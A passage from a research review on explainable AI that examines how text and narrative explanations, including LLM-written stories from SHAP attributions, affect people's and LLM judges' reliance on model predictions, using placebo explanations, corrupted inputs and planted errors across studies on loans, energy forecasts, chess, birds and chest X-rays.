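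When the AI disagreed with a participant's first choice, the participant switched 42.9% of the time. Among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation (95% interval 2.0 to 21.7), and 4.9 times as high with the chart (1.2 to 20.7). The intervals overlap almost completely, so these results are not evidence that the text was more persuasive than the chart. The text had a much smaller effect among people with experience of AI.

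The table shows how often people switched to the AI's suggestion when it was right and when it was wrong.

| Participants and format | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI experience, text | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| AI experience, text | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| AI experience, bar chart | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience followed wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones when they read the text. With the bar chart, they switched to right suggestions 72.6% of the time. People with AI experience were more selective with the text, but with the chart they switched to wrong suggestions slightly more often than to right ones. Which format encourages overreliance may therefore depend on the reader's experience with AI.

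This is a hypothesis that needs another experiment. Spillner and colleagues designed their study for other questions and report these percentages without testing the differences between formats. The published averages imply that only about a fifth of the relevant decisions came from people without AI experience, so the 73.3% figure is probably based on a few dozen decisions.

Many participants did not read the explanations closely. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants missed it. But that case was the easiest of the 15, and the AI had agreed with everyone's first choice. People generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it, since they had little to gain from studying reasons for a decision they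 had already made.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) also tested text and visual explanations, using a task about choosing meals for people with diabetes. Each format had only 18 participants, the visuals showed the AI's attention instead of SHAP values, and the published results contradict one another on whether the visuals improved accuracy. The study is too weak to show that either format is better.

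*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports stronger evidence of overreliance on a language model's prose. The researchers gave 306 people ten loan applications and a model that was right 70% of the time. As in the dropout experiment, participants decided alone before they saw the prediction. One group then saw no explanation, and another had a dashboard with a SHAP chart and four other kinds of explanation. Two groups got the same explanations through a scripted chat, which for one of them also referred to the features the user had considered important. The last group could ask GPT-4 questions, and it called up the explanations and described them in its own words.

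The two middle columns cover cases where the participant and the model initially disagreed and one of them was right. They give the average share of these cases in which participants chose correctly.

| Interface | Switched to a right prediction | Kept their own right decision | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% |
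| Scripted chat about the user's reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Every interface with explanations made people significantly worse at keeping a correct decision when the model was wrong. The GPT-4 group did worst, significantly worse than the dashboard group. It was no better at accepting correct predictions, so the language model seems to have increased overreliance with no offsetting benefit. These effects are barely visible in the overall figures. People agreed with the model 86% of the time with the dashboard and 89% with GPT-4, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups.

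The GPT-4 group was also worse than the dashboard group at identifying the features that mattered most to the model according to SHAP, even though its members spent an average of 62 minutes on the experiment, compared with 34. People apparently understood the attribution less well from a conversation in fluent prose than from the dashboard.

This result may not apply to a short narrative that a bank places under a prediction. GPT-4 answered questions about several kinds of explanation, so its prose was not simply a narration of SHAP values. He and colleagues also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside their preregistered plan. The long conversation may have tired people or made the system seem more capable than it was. The scripted chat did not differ significantly from the dashboard in how often people kept their own correct decisions, which suggests that the chat format alone did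 not cause the effect. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of GPT-4's wording from the effect of being free to ask it anything.

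## Checking whether the content of the prose matters

People often follow a model more when its predictions come with prose. The reasons in the text may have convinced them, or seeing a fluent paragraph may have been enough. A placebo narrative helps distinguish these possibilities because it contains no information about the case, so any effect it has must come from something else.

To test this with the invented loan applicant, a bank could show the same prediction and chart to three groups of staff. One group gets no text, another gets the story about this applicant, and another gets a story about somebody else. Two subtractions then divide up any rise in confidence:

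effect of having some text = confidence with placebo − confidence with no text

effect of the right content = confidence with the right text − confidence with placebo

If average confidence were 3.2 with no text, 3.6 with the placebo and 3.7 with the right story, 0.4 of the 0.5-point rise would not depend on what the text said about this applicant.

Some researchers make a placebo by writing empty text, which only restates what the reader already knows. Others swap the texts of different cases. Swapped text is as detailed as the original but, unlike empty text, it contradicts the chart beside it, so a reader who notices should become less confident.

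### From a photocopier to a diet app

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, tested whether people would accept an empty reason for a request. A researcher asked people using a library photocopier to let them go first to copy either five or 20 pages. For five pages, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which anyone at a photocopier could give.

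People were more willing to accept an empty reason when the favour was small. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, and it suggests that a placebo explanation might work less well on a loan officer than on someone with a few pages to copy.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same thing with a diet app. Thirty people, ten in each group, planned meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Its placebo text gave reasons such as "because they are necessary for the algorithm", while the real text mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

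The median rating for "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with the placebo and 5 with the real text. The placebo and the real text had the same median on most of the other questions. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, compared with four people in each of the other groups.

The difference between four people and none could easily be due to chance in groups this small (p is about .09 by a rough calculation). The placebo also had some content, because it promised that users would "reach the best result with the recommendation". The four people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies include a placebo group, because comparing an explanation only with no explanation cannot show whether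 its content had any effect.

### High ratings for text without an attribution

Language models can easily produce convincing text, even with no attribution behind it. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had three language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied the forecasting model, the prompt and the attribution method (SHAP, LIME or none). Two LLM judges, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each text from 1 to 5, with no human raters.

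| Attribution given to the writer | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Texts written without attributions scored almost as well as the others. The only significant difference was a small one in relevance to experts. A language model given the time of year and the previous weeks' consumption can write sensibly about winter heating without information about what drove the forecast. "Accuracy" meant agreement with the information the writer had received, so a text could score well without containing any attributions.

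The choice of language model to write the text mattered far more. DeepSeek-R1's texts averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and those of Llama-3-8B, a much smaller model, 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, so some of its lead could come from favoring its own texts, although averaging its scores with GPT-4's should have reduced this. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the quality of the texts and not whether anyone would make better decisions with them.

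### Five tests on energy forecasts

The same group tested usefulness in *Quality Without Usefulness*. They kept the household data and used the setup that had scored high at low cost. For each of 60 weeks, a forecasting model built from decision trees predicted consumption from the previous seven weeks' consumption, the week of the year and the number of public holidays. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one text for each week from the SHAP values.

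The same two language models then acted as the readers, with prompts that described them as having a limited background in statistics. They made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, but these came from only two readers and one household.

The texts had at most six bullet points and 200 words, so they were closer to direct text than to a story. One example explained a forecast of 175 kWh for a week in November 2009. It listed the largest contributions (+24.0 for the week of the year, −13.5 and −11.8 for two earlier weeks' consumption), gave the model's usual error and ended with the advice "You can reasonably trust the prediction", with a margin of 25 kWh. Actual consumption was 208 kWh, outside that margin.

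The judges estimated how far off each forecast was, choosing from under 5%, 5–15%, 15–30%, and 30% or more. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Every condition included the forecast and the inputs. The error figures in the table are the model's average errors over the whole test period.

| Added information | Correct | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
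| Error figures | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and error figures | 41.7% | 3.81 |
| SHAP values, error figures and text | 39.2% | 3.92 |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of the text. Accuracy was slightly lower with text (odds ratio 0.83), but the interval, 0.47 to 1.48, includes 1, which would mean no difference. The small drop may also come from the scoring, because the researchers counted an answer as wrong when their software could not read it, and unreadable answers were more common with text (16%, against 11% without). When these answers are excluded, accuracy was 46.5% with text and 46.7% without.

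The researchers conclude that text inflates confidence, but this experiment provides little support for that. Confidence rose by 0.59 points from the top row to the bottom row, and 0.48 of those points came before the judges had seen any text. The text added only 0.11 points, which was not significant (p = .62). The researchers also found that confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 to 3.90, but it had already reached 3.83 with the SHAP values and error figures, before the text was added.

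The task was also a poor test of usefulness. The correct answer was 5–15% for 29 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always chose it would have been right 48% of the time, more often than the judges were in any of the five conditions. The prompt discouraged this by telling the judges not to default to a "safe" middle answer. SHAP values don't show how wrong a forecast is, so a text that restates them can hardly help judges choose the right answer.

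The placebo experiment used the same task, and the judges always saw the SHAP values and error figures. To make the placebos, the researchers shuffled the texts so that each week got one written about a different week. Every text appeared both with its own week and as a placebo, so the two sets matched exactly in length, vocabulary and fluency.

| Text | Correct | Mean confidence | Rated confidence 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
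|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| Right week | 47.9% | 3.95 | 6% | 93% | 1% |
| Different week | 45.8% | 3.90 | 16% | 78% | 6% |

The right text raised confidence significantly (p = .002), while the placebo's effect was borderline (p = .051). Confidence did not differ significantly between the two (p = .12). The researchers take this to mean that the presence of text raises confidence, whatever its content.

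The averages are compatible with that, since the rise with the placebo was 0.09 points, about two thirds of the 0.14-point rise with the right text. But failing to find a difference doesn't rule one out. The odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.5 times as high with the right text as with the placebo, with a rough 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.6.

The two texts also changed the individual ratings differently. With the right text, many answers moved from a 3 to a 4. With the placebo, nearly as many answers stayed at 3 as before. Its average rose mainly because 15 of the 240 answers received a 5, though only two of those 15 were correct.

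The two judges also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right text but only to 3.71 with the placebo. GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with the right text and rose to 4.09 with the placebo. So the content may well have affected DeepSeek-R1's confidence, and the overall averages are similar because they combine two different patterns. The researchers could not test this difference properly because their statistical model did not produce usable standard errors.

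The placebo also contained information. Four of the six bullet points in the November example (the baseline, the model's reliability, its usual error and the advice to trust it) would be about as accurate for any other week in the data. Swapping texts changes the contributions but keeps this general reassurance. If the reassurance raised confidence, the content of the prose did matter, though not the content about the individual week.

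In the third experiment, the researchers changed the three most influential inputs for each week, such as by raising or lowering an earlier week's consumption by 25%. They then reran the model and asked the judges whether the new forecast would be higher than, lower than or within 5% of the old one. In the fourth experiment, the judges studied five earlier forecasts and their actual errors, with or without texts. They then estimated the error of a new forecast, which always came without a text.

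| Task | Correct without text | Correct with text | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Confidence without and with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect of changed inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 (0.79 to 2.37) | 3.97 and 4.00 |
| Learn from five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 (0.75 to 4.61) | 3.57 and 3.57 |

Neither improvement was significant, but the intervals are wide. The text could have more than doubled the odds of correctly predicting the effect of changed inputs, or lowered them by a fifth. The result for learning is even less certain, because consecutive weeks shared four of their five examples and only DeepSeek-R1 seemed to benefit (from 31% to 40%), while GPT-4o stayed at about 41%.

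The researchers would call an effect negligible only if there was a 95% probability that its odds ratio was between 0.84 and 1.20. The probability was 28% for changed inputs, 13% for learning, and 43% for the difference in accuracy between the right text and the placebo. The experiments therefore failed to find a benefit, which is much weaker than finding that there is none.

For changed inputs, the text may have helped the judges recognize when they were right. With text, they were right 24% of the time when their confidence was 3, 63% when it was 4 and 71% when it was 5. With only SHAP values, they were right 41%, 56% and 56% of the time. However, only one of two published tests of this pattern was significant at the .05 level (p = .019 and p = .095).

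### Corrupted inputs

The fifth experiment produced the clearest effect. The researchers corrupted the consumption figures for the preceding weeks, making them far too low in the cold season and far too high in the warm season. The forecasting model then made new predictions, and the language models wrote new texts from the resulting SHAP values. The texts could therefore describe these values accurately even though the forecasts had become worthless. The judges had to say whether each forecast was reliable.

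| Inputs | Correct without text | Correct with text |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (correct answer "reliable") | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Corrupted (correct answer "unreliable") | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The judges spotted half as many corrupted forecasts with the text. This drop was significant (p = .0003), and so was the difference between the text's effects on normal and corrupted weeks (p = .002). Confidence stayed close to 4 in every condition.

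Nearly all of the drop came from DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate fell from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o rated almost every forecast reliable. It detected three of 60 corrupted forecasts without text and one of 120 with it, so its detection rate had little room to fall.

The researchers suggest that the drop occurred because the text rationalized the odd inputs, making a strange forecast sound normal. If so, the text should have reassured the judges more about corrupted weeks than about normal ones. But by the researchers' own estimates, it had almost the same effect on both, multiplying the odds of the answer "reliable" by about 3.3 for normal weeks and about 3.1 for corrupted ones. Since that answer is right for normal weeks and wrong for corrupted ones, this similar effect appears in the table as a small gain for normal weeks and a large loss for corrupted ones.

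A simpler reading is that the text made the judges more likely to answer "reliable" whatever the inputs were. The estimate for normal weeks is imprecise because the judges were already right 95% of the time. The text may therefore have given some extra reassurance about corrupted weeks, but that isn't needed to explain the data.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common corrupted inputs are and how much harm a missed one does. Suppose 20 of 1,000 forecasts are corrupted. At the rates in the table, judges without text would miss 14 of them and raise 49 false alarms. Judges with text would miss 17 and raise about 16 false alarms. An energy company might prefer the text because it reduces false alarms, but a hospital probably would not, because one missed error could harm a patient.

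A simple range check would also have flagged every corrupted input, because the researchers set the most recent week's consumption about 20% below the lowest value in the data or 20% above the highest. They recommend showing a separate out-of-range warning before the text.

### Placebo text with human readers

All of these results come from language models, which may not respond to text as people do. For example, a language model processes every word of an explanation, while people often skim. The researchers expect the gap between quality and usefulness to be larger for people but did not test this.

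The two closest human experiments compare uninformative text with informative text. In both, the researchers wrote the explanations to justify an AI assistant's correct answers, so the text was neither a narrated attribution nor a language model's reasoning.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used chess puzzles. Some participants received a placebo explanation after a mistake, such as "This move is the most advantageous". Others received a useful reason, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", which means the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Another group saw only the recommended move. After the practice puzzles, everyone had to solve new ones without help.

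Satisfaction with the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .85). But on the new puzzles, people who had read useful reasons scored higher than people who had read placebos (p = .024). The placebo group had the highest average score of the three groups during practice, but its average dropped by 21% in the test. The evidence is fairly weak because the researchers excluded 44% of the test attempts as incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, leaving 20 to 25 people in each group.

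In the larger experiment in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 participants chose the age at which fictional Americans should start claiming their Social Security pension to receive the most money over their lifetime. For a person who would live long, the placebo text stated that claiming at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The useful text added the reason: waiting increases the monthly payments, and a long life leaves time to collect them.

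| Text during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebo | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

Participants made significantly smaller errors with the useful text than with the placebo (p = .003). Compared with participants who saw no text, they did not make significantly smaller errors (p = .07), but they did earn a significantly larger bonus for accuracy (p = .04). Average satisfaction with the assistant was nearly the same for both texts, and an equivalence test indicated that any difference was smaller than half a point on a seven-point scale (p = .048).

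That equality covers statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent". Participants may have rated the useful text slightly higher when asked how much the explanations had helped them, but the data could not establish either a difference or an equality. Readers may therefore have some sense of which text is useful if a survey asks them directly.

Shymanski and colleagues expected people to prefer a placebo to no explanation, but neither experiment confirmed this. In the pension task, satisfaction depended more on performance. People who made smaller errors were happier with their practice, whichever text they had read. This counts against the idea that any fluent text will please users, at least when they learn after each attempt how wrong they were. The finding may not apply to a bank's staff, who may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid.

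The content mattered here because readers who learned why a long life favours a late claim could apply that reason to new cases. The energy texts listed contributions for a single week, so the judges had much less they could apply to other cases.

### Length and stated certainty

Neither experiment asked people how likely the AI was to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the chance that each was correct. The explanations were the models' own reasoning, with no attribution or chart.

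In the main experiment on wording, 179 of these people saw explanations of three lengths. The longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the language model, and the middle ones had 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of certainty, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor for long explanations raising confidence more than short ones was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as likely if this effect existed as if it did not. The evidence that short explanations raised confidence more than a bare statement was even stronger.

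The extra confidence did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statements, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one.

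Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people use length as a shallow cue. That is plausible, but the longer explanations also contained more reasons, which may have convinced some readers. Padding a short explanation with irrelevant sentences would test the effect of length alone. Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers, whereas a loan officer can check a narrative explanation against the application.

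Stated certainty strongly affected people's ratings, which were lower after "I am somewhat sure" than after "I am sure", and much lower still after "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases where this wording matched the language model's internal estimate of how likely it was to be right, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. They still did not answer more questions correctly themselves, because they had no better answer to offer when they doubted the language model's.

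So people respond to at least one part of the content, and that part helps them when it is accurate. An attribution story usually lacks this information for the individual case. The energy texts based their statements about reliability on the model's average performance in normal weeks, which doesn't measure how reliable the model is in a week with corrupted inputs.

### Fluency, length or reassurance

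*Quality Without Usefulness* proposes that readers treat fluency as a sign of credibility. Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish between weighing an argument and relying on surface features such as how well it reads. People tend to rely on surface features when they have little reason to think hard. The mediation result of Truss and colleagues is consistent with this account but does not test it.

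The swapped texts were exactly as fluent as the correct ones, so these experiments can separate the effect of the week's facts from that of everything else in the text, including its length and its advice to trust the forecast. They cannot show which of these other features raised confidence, and none of the experiments varied fluency while keeping the facts the same.

Some human studies also contradict a simple rule that more text, or more plausible text, brings more trust:

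- Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations than when it gave none.
- In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), full explanations of a software agent's behaviour lowered trust compared with no explanation, possibly because they were too long or complex.
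- Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

People in these experiments apparently noticed something about the content or found the explanation a burden. Both are possible with a SHAP story, especially if the reader knows the applicant or can see the chart on the same screen.

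The corrupted energy forecasts would be a good case for testing which account is right, because text had its largest effect there and the researchers used no placebo. A new experiment could give human readers the original text, a text from a normal week, or the original text without its sentences about reliability. If detection recovered without those sentences, the reassurance would be the cause, and a developer could remove it by changing one line of the prompt.

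## Planting errors to see whether users notice them

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, researchers corrupted a forecasting model's inputs, and LLM judges caught fewer of the bad forecasts with an explanatory text than without one. Researchers can also plant errors after the input stage. For example, producing a narrative about a loan applicant takes four steps: the bank records the applicant's data, a model makes a prediction, SHAP divides the prediction among the features, and a language model describes the result. An error can be planted at any of these steps, and the choice of step largely determines who could notice it.

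### Four places for an error

The examples in this table use the invented applicant, whose estimated risk of default is 57%.

| Where the error is | Example | What a chart reader can see | What a story reader can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input data | The applicant has cleared the overdraft, but the bank's record is out of date | "Overdrawn" beside the longest bar | "The main reason is the overdrawn account" |
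| Prediction | The applicant would have repaid the loan | Accurate bars for a wrong prediction | Accurate reasons for a wrong prediction |
| Attribution | A software fault swaps the contributions of the account and the credit history | A good credit history with a long bar towards default | Possibly nothing odd, if the language model has smoothed it over |
| Narration | The story blames a bad credit history | No error, because the chart is correct | A plausible sentence |

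The applicant is the best person to catch an error in the input data, because the data describe their own life. They can catch it from either a narrative or a chart, provided it includes the feature that is wrong. The invented story leaves out the credit history, so nobody could learn from it that the bank had recorded that history wrongly.

Only outside information, such as a job offer that the model doesn't know about, can expose a wrong prediction with an accurate explanation.

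Readers can sometimes find an error in the attribution by simple addition, since SHAP contributions must add up to the prediction. If a fault reversed the sign of credit history's contribution, the total would be 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.67, which does not match the prediction of 0.57. Readers of a story without numbers cannot make this check. Swapping two contributions leaves the total unchanged, but a chart reader might still wonder why a good credit history has a long bar pointing towards default.

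Only prose can introduce an error in the narration, and readers who don't also have the chart have nothing to compare the story with.

### A tenant described as a homeowner

The loan story in which GPT-4 gave a tenant "their own house" contains an error of this last kind. The table Martens and colleagues published lists housing as "rent" but also has "real estate" under property, which may have caused the error. The researchers did not plant it, and they did not select the story either, since they printed GPT-4's first response.

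A reader cannot catch this error without the applicant's record. The applicant is 27, unemployed and has less than 100 marks in savings, so owning a house would be a little surprising but not impossible. Even a force plot might not help, because housing may contribute too little to the prediction to be labeled.

The applicant would notice the error at once but might well draw the wrong conclusion, because they can't tell from the story alone whether the error is in the narration or in the input data. A tenant who reads that they own a house has good reason to think that the bank's records are wrong and that the model used the wrong value. But the record was right, so there is nothing in it to correct and the decision would stand.

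Applicants can recognize mistakes about themselves but not mistakes about the prediction model, such as a claim that a feature raised their risk when it lowered it. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured both kinds of mistake in stories that five language models wrote from unaltered SHAP values. Each language model wrote 400 stories for people who had received an unfavourable decision about credit, a promotion, schooling or law school admission. The table shows how often the stories were right.

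| Language model | Feature values | Direction of each effect | Order of importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

The small models got most facts about people right but often reversed their effects on the prediction. In 86% of these reversals, the story presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements plausible falsehoods. In the employee data, having one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but gpt-4o-mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. The study had no human readers, but an employee probably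 couldn't spot this error without seeing the SHAP values.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) contains a complete credit story in which three of the four claims are backwards. In the story, a borrower's risk is high because of age, income, home ownership status and the plan to spend the loan on a business venture. According to the attribution, the borrower's age, income and venture all *lowered* the risk. The size of the loan did raise the risk, but the story leaves it out. The researchers judged that the text would pass a casual review, although they do not report testing this on readers. A chart would have exposed the errors quickly, because three bars would have pointed toward lower risk.

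### Anomalies that vanish before anyone reads them

A researcher could test whether story readers notice a faulty attribution by altering a SHAP table and having a language model describe it. *How good is my story?* reports a test of four language models from 2024 on such tables. The researchers started with 60 tables about credit applicants, pupils and football teams, each listing the four most important features. They then reversed every sign and the order of importance. In an altered table, scoring five goals might reduce a team's chance of winning the Man of the Match award.

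If the language models had described the altered tables faithfully, they would have given a feature its original sign only by mistake. The researchers expected this in about 4% of cases, based on the models' error rates with unaltered tables. Mistral Large gave the original sign in 15% to 18% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 24% to 27%, and GPT-4o and Llama 3 in 29% to 31%. Each story covered four features, so GPT-4o and Llama 3 restored more than one original sign per story on average.

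The researchers suggest that language models trust their general knowledge over a table that contradicts it. In 320 stories about pupils, the models restored the original sign for past failures more often than for any other feature, and it is hard to explain why failing earlier classes would help someone pass. The restored signs also tended to be intuitive, but this is weaker evidence because most of the original signs were intuitive anyway.

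The altered stories did not sound strange either. The researchers measured the perplexity of the assumptions in each story, such as "scoring goals is a key factor in determining a team's performance". With Llama 3 and Mistral Large, these assumptions were slightly more predictable in the altered stories than in the accurate ones.

An error planted in the attribution may therefore never reach the reader. If a language model restored 30 of 100 reversed signs, a perfectly attentive reader could find only 70, and a researcher who had not checked the texts would count the other 30 as errors the reader missed. A model might restore a single reversed sign more or less often, since this experiment reversed every sign at once.

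A story that reverses an implausible effect to make it plausible does more harm when the anomaly is real than when it was planted. In the credit data used by Van den Bulck and colleagues, having no checking account, no known savings or a "critical" credit history lowered the predicted risk. An auditor would want to know about these effects, because they may point to a flaw in the model or its training data. The stories by gpt-4o-mini never described these effects correctly, while those by the more capable claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

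### Heatmaps that point to the wrong place

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people see a faulty attribution in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Their 200 participants looked at wavy lines and predicted whether a simulated AI would put each one in class A or class B. Every line was random except for one short stretch, which had an added peak in class A and an added dip in class B. The random part contained similar peaks and dips, so participants needed a coloured heatmap, designed to look like a feature attribution, to know where to look.

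For one group, the heatmap covered the correct stretch. For the others, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered that stretch. Participants practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Correct predictions | People who could describe the AI's rule |
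|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

In the 70% group, the heatmap was off by only nine of the line's 200 points, yet accuracy was close to chance. The difference between the 85% and 100% groups was inconclusive, at 6.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.7 to 14.8).

Accuracy was hardly lower in the 55% group than in the 70% group. Baer and colleagues interpret this as a sign of a threshold beyond which further errors make little difference. But people in the 70% group were already scoring close to chance, so accuracy had little room to fall further.

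Participants' own ratings were a poor indicator of the problem. With correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 40% in the 70% group and 37% in the 55% group still agreed. Self-rated understanding was associated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and then only modestly.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help. It also didn't include prose explanations. A sentence such as "the AI relied on a stretch near the middle" might have been equally true of the correct and shifted heatmaps, because it is too vague for a nine-point error to make it false. Vague wording could therefore keep a small attribution error from misleading readers, but it would also keep them from noticing the error.

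### Right advice with a wrong explanation

Baer and colleagues chose a task in which nobody had relevant knowledge, but people who know the subject have a better chance of spotting a bad explanation. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied 136 people, most of whom had some knowledge of birds. Each participant identified the species in twelve photographs, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion and explanation. Six suggestions were right and six were wrong, and half of the explanations in each group were wrong.

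Some participants got a text that described the bird's features, such as a yellow belly and a grey head. A wrong text included a feature that the suggested species doesn't have. Other participants saw the three most similar photographs in the AI's training data, and a wrong set had at least two birds of another species. The researchers selected these errors from the output of real AI models rather than writing them. The texts came from a model built to justify bird classifications, so they were not attributions put into words.

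When the AI's suggestion was right, wrong photographs made non-experts less willing to accept it. Among non-experts who started with a wrong answer, the share who switched to the right suggestion was 26 percentage points lower with wrong photographs than with correct ones (p = .01). The gap between wrong and correct texts was only 3 points (p = .68).

So wrong text may do less damage than wrong photographs. But readers may also have missed the mistake in the text and accepted the suggestion as they would have anyway, which helped them here because the suggestion was right. The errors also differed in size, since one wrong detail about plumage is harder to spot than two pictures of the wrong bird. Morrison and colleagues say they did not intend to compare the formats directly.

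A faulty explanation can be useful when the AI's suggestion is wrong. Explanations counted as correct if they matched the suggested species, even if that was not the true species. When the AI suggested the wrong species, experts who had started with the right answer kept it 57% of the time with wrong photographs, but only 29% of the time with correct ones. Three matching photographs made the mistake look well supported, whereas a mixed set gave experts a reason to doubt it. With texts, the difference was 9 points and not significant.

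The wording of the explanations made no clear difference to any of this. Some began with "definitely" or "clearly" and others with "might be" or "appears to be", but people relied on the AI about equally with both.

Wrong explanations can also have lasting effects. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect text explanations left people worse at the task even after they stopped using the AI. A loan officer who reads many plausible but false explanations might pick up wrong ideas about who defaults.

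### Wrong advice about chest X-rays

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) ran a more realistic experiment with 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with help from an AI that suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. They marked each finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present", and the best fifth of participants earned double pay.

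Participants saw only the AI's advice for 20 of the X-rays. For the others, they also saw a saliency map (a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction), a text explanation, or both, with 20 X-rays for each of these three options. They believed they were using four different AI systems, but the same classifier produced all the advice.

Three experienced radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much of its information was clinically correct. Kayser and colleagues then divided the explanations into poor and good at the midpoint of the ratings. When the AI's advice was wrong, a poor explanation could help because its mistakes might alert users to the error, while a good one could do harm because its accurate details might make the wrong finding more convincing.

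Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy. The differences appeared when the researchers separated the cases:

| Advice | Explanation | Result with text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | All | Accuracy 6.2 points lower than with maps and 7.3 lower than with both |
| Wrong | Higher-rated | People 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation |
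| Right | Lower-rated | Accuracy 6.6 points higher than with maps and 5.7 higher than with both |

These results fit a general tendency to agree with advice that comes with text. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had only text, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The extra agreement hurt them when the AI was wrong and helped them when it was right but poorly explained, so the two effects largely cancelled out overall.

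Explanation quality mattered less with text than with maps. When the explanation's quality did not match the advice, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with maps and 3.9 points with both formats (p = .06), but there was no such effect with text. As in the bird experiment, people may have overlooked the mistakes in the texts or not known how to interpret them.

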